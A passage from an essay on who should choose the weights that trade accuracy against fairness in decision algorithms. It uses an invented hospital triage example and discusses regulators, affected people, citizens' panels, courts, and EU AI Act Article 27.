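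Rambachan and colleagues then turn to private operators, some of whom want to discriminate. Normally a regulator can't tell whether a firm uses a characteristic because it predicts the outcome or because it screens out a disadvantaged group. If firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can tell, and in the model discrimination disappears. This second result is limited because it assumes that the regulator only wants to stop discrimination, not to give a disadvantaged group extra weight, and that the groups have the same average outcomes once the model takes their other characteristics into account.

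A more basic limitation is that Rambachan and colleagues start with the planner's weights and don't ask where she got them. They also acknowledge that they assume everyone agrees on which outcome to predict. Their example of what can go wrong is a health-care algorithm that predicted the cost of treating patients, which mattered to the provider, rather than the patients' health, and produced large racial disparities. The invented hospital would face the same problem if some people defined an emergency as a patient who needed surgery and others as anyone in severe pain.

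Legislators may also be answerable to the wrong people. Many patients who need an interpreter may be foreign nationals who cannot vote, and most voters will never need an interpreter. Wong adds that legislation changes slowly, and that algorithms can create disadvantages for groups that discrimination law has never recognised. Patients without a regular doctor might be one such group.

### The people affected

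Under the current setting, a patient who needs an interpreter is three times as likely as other patients to have an emergency missed. Wong cites a long-standing view in moral philosophy that it is wrong, other things being equal, to impose a serious risk on people without their consent. Affected people may also know things that others don't. In the welfare experiments, non-claimants misjudged what claimants wanted.

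Consent can't settle the matter, though, because every setting puts somebody at risk. The strict setting protects patients who need an interpreter but keeps other sick people waiting. If each group must agree to the risks it bears, the hospital may have no setting it can use.

Under the less demanding all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It is hard to work out who that is because, as Goodin points out in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, who is affected depends on what the group decides, and what it decides depends on who belongs to it. Patients in the next town may notice nothing if the hospital keeps its current setting, but if it adopts the strict one and waiting times rise, ambulances may go to their hospital instead, which would affect them. The hospital has to settle who votes before it knows the result.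 Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is potentially almost everybody.

That answer is consistent, but it makes the principle much less useful. The hospital wanted a reason to listen especially to patients who need an interpreter, but the principle now supports consulting the whole region. Under a rival principle, only people subject to a decision get a say. This would include the patients whom the algorithm ranks and leave out taxpayers, but it would also include tourists who fall ill in the region.

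Even after the voters are chosen, someone must decide how much each vote should count. With one vote each, the 45,000 patients who don't need an interpreter could outvote the 5,000 who do. They might well prefer the current setting, since the other settings would make them wait longer without catching any more of their own emergencies. The hospital could give more votes to people with more at stake, but somebody would first have to weigh a missed emergency against an extra hour in the waiting room, which is what the vote was supposed to decide.

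### The general public

Taxpayers fund the hospital, and almost anyone could become a patient. A person who doesn't know which kind of patient they will be has a reason to take both kinds of harm seriously. The hospital could ask a panel of randomly selected citizens to choose a setting after several days of hearing from doctors and patients. Random selection keeps organised groups from filling the panel, and the extra time lets members correct the hasty answers that people often give in surveys.

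A small random panel can leave out a minority group entirely. If 10% of the population needs an interpreter, a random panel of 24 will include two or three of them on average, but it has about an 8% chance of including none. If a medical condition affects 1% of people, the chance that nobody on the panel has it is 79%. The hospital could reserve seats for the groups most at risk, but it would then be choosing part of the panel itself.

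A panel also has to give reasons, and political philosophers have a standard for judging them. Public reason, which John Rawls developed, requires people with power over others to justify how they use it on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or way of life. "More patients will survive" and "nobody should face triple the risk because of the language they speak" meet that standard, but "our most generous donors prefer it" does not. The standard also applies to the people affected, so patients who were seen sooner because of a bias in the records couldn't object to losing that advantage simply because they liked it.

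Public reason rules out some weights, such as a negative one on the safety of an unpopular minority. It doesn't choose between the middle and strict settings, because reasonable people could defend either. Wong's solution is a procedure called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin first developed for health insurers that have to refuse some treatments. It has four conditions:

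- the decision and the reasons for it are public
- the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant
- people can appeal, and the decision-maker can revise the decision
- somebody enforces the other three conditions

Either the hospital's managers or a regulator could meet these conditions, so the procedure constrains whoever decides but doesn't determine who should decide. The third condition would be the hardest for a citizens' panel to meet, because once the panel disbands, nobody is left to hear an appeal or explain why the setting went wrong.

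### Courts

All the claims so far allow one person's loss to count against another's gain. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps", meaning they override ordinary arguments about the general good. A court can enforce a right for a single patient, even if that patient has no allies and no vote.

In the Test-Achats case of 2011, the European Court of Justice stopped insurers from charging men and women different premiums, even though sex helped to predict claims. The court did not weigh the loss of accuracy against the gain in equality. Young women, who had been paying less for car insurance than young men, lost that advantage.

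A court might find that the hospital discriminates by ethnic origin when it misses emergencies three times as often among people who speak another language. The court could then forbid the current setting. It would have much less basis for choosing between a gap of 4 points and a gap of 1. If it required no gap at all, it would have to ignore the patients who wait longer because of thousands of false alarms, and they may also have a right to timely care.

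Courts can also act only when someone brings a case, and a patient sent home by mistake may never learn that an algorithm ranked them too low. Judges must also apply existing law, which is slow to change and leaves some groups unprotected.

### Who counts and who answers for mistakes

| Who decides | Who has a say | Who is hard to reach | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Managers and clinicians | Patients, unless managers ask them | The hospital, for harm that a patient can prove |
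| Legislators and regulators | Voters, through their representatives | Patients without a vote | Politicians, at elections about many other issues |
| Affected people | Patients and anyone else who counts as affected | People who are very ill or have not fallen ill yet | Nobody, unless they choose representatives who can be replaced |
| Citizens' panel | A random sample of the public | Members of small groups | Nobody, once the panel has dissolved |
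| Courts | People who sue | People who don't know they have a case | Judges, when a higher court reverses them |

None of these arrangements includes future patients. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions that proxies could represent people who can't take part, such as future generations. In the hospital, a proxy might argue against all three settings and for spending the €104,000 on interpreters at the triage desk, because better records would let the next model narrow the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy, or none. But future patients can't correct a proxy who misjudges them. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* uses future generations to test how far democracy can work by adding up people's interests, and when it has to aim at the right answer instead. A careful forecast of what future patients will need would probably serve them better than a proxy's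 vote.

### Dividing the decision

Each of the five claims suits a different part of the decision, so they compete less than they first appear to. The hospital might, for instance, let clinicians define an emergency but leave the weights to people outside its management. *Proximity Principle Adieu* similarly argues that the all-affected principle and its rival determine only who should vote on questions that people ought to settle by voting, and that other principles are needed to determine which questions those are. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that we need to consider together where and to whom a decision applies, who takes part, and which issues are on the agenda.

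In one common arrangement, the public sets bounds and the operator chooses within them. Suppose legislators cap the gap at 5 points. The hospital can no longer keep its current setting by default, and it will probably choose the middle one, which complies with the smallest loss of accuracy. Setting the cap well depends on the information legislators have. If the hospital shows them the current and strict settings but leaves out the middle one, they may think that narrowing the gap requires a large loss of accuracy and settle for a cap of 10 points. Full disclosure of the kind that Rambachan and colleagues propose would make it harder to leave out the middle setting.

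A single cap may also work badly for some hospitals. A hospital with even thinner records might have no workable setting below 5 points and have to rely on its nurses alone again, and they might miss more emergencies. The cap can entrench old priorities too. If better records later make a gap of 2 points easy to achieve, the hospital can still stay at 5 and say it is obeying the law.

The hospital could instead give the affected people a veto. A veto over changes would protect the status quo, so patients who need an interpreter would need the power to stop the hospital from using the algorithm. How much this power helps them depends on what would replace the algorithm, which now misses 12% of their emergencies. If nurses working alone would miss 15%, stopping the algorithm would make these patients worse off, and the hospital knows they are unlikely to do it. If nurses would miss only 7%,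 the patients could credibly threaten to stop it. The hospital would then have to offer them a miss rate below 7%, which only the strict setting achieves.

Giving a veto to the people who bear the errors is the most direct protection against entrenchment, because the operator can't carry on without their agreement. It is also the option most likely to produce deadlock. Other patients could reasonably ask for a veto over longer waiting times, and the hospital might find no setting that both groups accept. The hospital also has to decide who represents 5,000 people a year, most of whom visit once and never meet one another.

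A third arrangement is to publish the weights with an expiry date. The hospital might adopt a *w* of 0.4 for three years, after which the weight would need fresh approval. The hospital would then have to defend an old priority that would otherwise continue unnoticed. This should also be easy to carry out if the weights affect only the cut-offs, because the hospital could change them without rebuilding the model.

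The effect depends on what happens if nobody renews the weights in time. If the old weights stay in force until someone agrees on new ones, whoever likes them has a reason to delay. If the algorithm has to stop, patients may suffer. The strict setting might be a better default because it is safe to use but expensive enough for the hospital to want a new decision. Each renewal also takes staff time and favours groups with the resources to take part every three years. Frequent changes make it harder to learn whether a setting worked.

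People need to understand what a published number means in practice before they can challenge it. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that transparency about government algorithms can leave the public dependent on experts and officials, and proposes explanations that make public scrutiny easier. Many patients who couldn't argue with a *w* of 0.4 could argue with a hospital's decision to accept 26 false alarms, but not 68, to catch one more emergency.

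### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to consider people before using an algorithm on them. Article 27 requires certain operators of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to assess risk or set prices for life and health cover. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the invented hospital and lender would both have to do an assessment if they were in the EU.

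The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, on the European Commission's help site, sets out the six things an assessment must describe:

- how the operator will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee it
- what the operator will do if those harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The hospital would have to identify patients who need an interpreter and describe the risk of missing their emergencies. It would not have to state how much accuracy it was willing to give up to reduce that risk, or who chose that amount. It would have to send the results to the national authority that supervises AI systems, but the article doesn't require it to wait for approval.

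Article 27 does not require operators to consult anyone, so a hospital could comply without doing so. The only mention of consultation is in recital 96, part of the Act's introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no obligation by itself. According to the recital, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, operators "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate".

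Critics noticed this early. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU objects to the article's limited scope, its minimal procedural safeguards and the lack of a binding requirement for public participation. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, calls stakeholder engagement essential to fundamental rights impact assessments and asked the Commission to consult the public on the questionnaire that operators will fill in. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers public authorities a five-phase method that goes beyond filling in a form, but they are not required to use it.

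As of December 2026, operators don't yet have to do even this. The duty was to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for lending, triage and the other uses on the same list. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep an old credit model for years without assessing it under Article 27, which gives it a reason to leave the existing weights alone.

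The same regulation lets operators reuse parts of the assessment that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, already requires for risky uses of personal data. The GDPR is somewhat stronger on consultation, because it requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". This duty is loose and concerns the use of people's data in general, so an organisation can fulfil it without mentioning a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

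### Has any public body bound itself?

No public body appears to have promised in advance to adopt whatever weights its stakeholders set. The American transplant network came closest with its lung scoring system, but its board kept the final decision and later changed the weights itself. Similarly, Oakland's council can reject its privacy commission's advice.

Part of the reason may be legal. Under English law, for example, a public body with the power to make a decision generally can't commit itself to following someone else's choice in every case. If the invented hospital were a public one in England, it could promise to adopt the panel's setting unless it published a good reason not to, but a court might not uphold a stronger promise. Legislators could remove that obstacle by giving the panel itself the power to decide.
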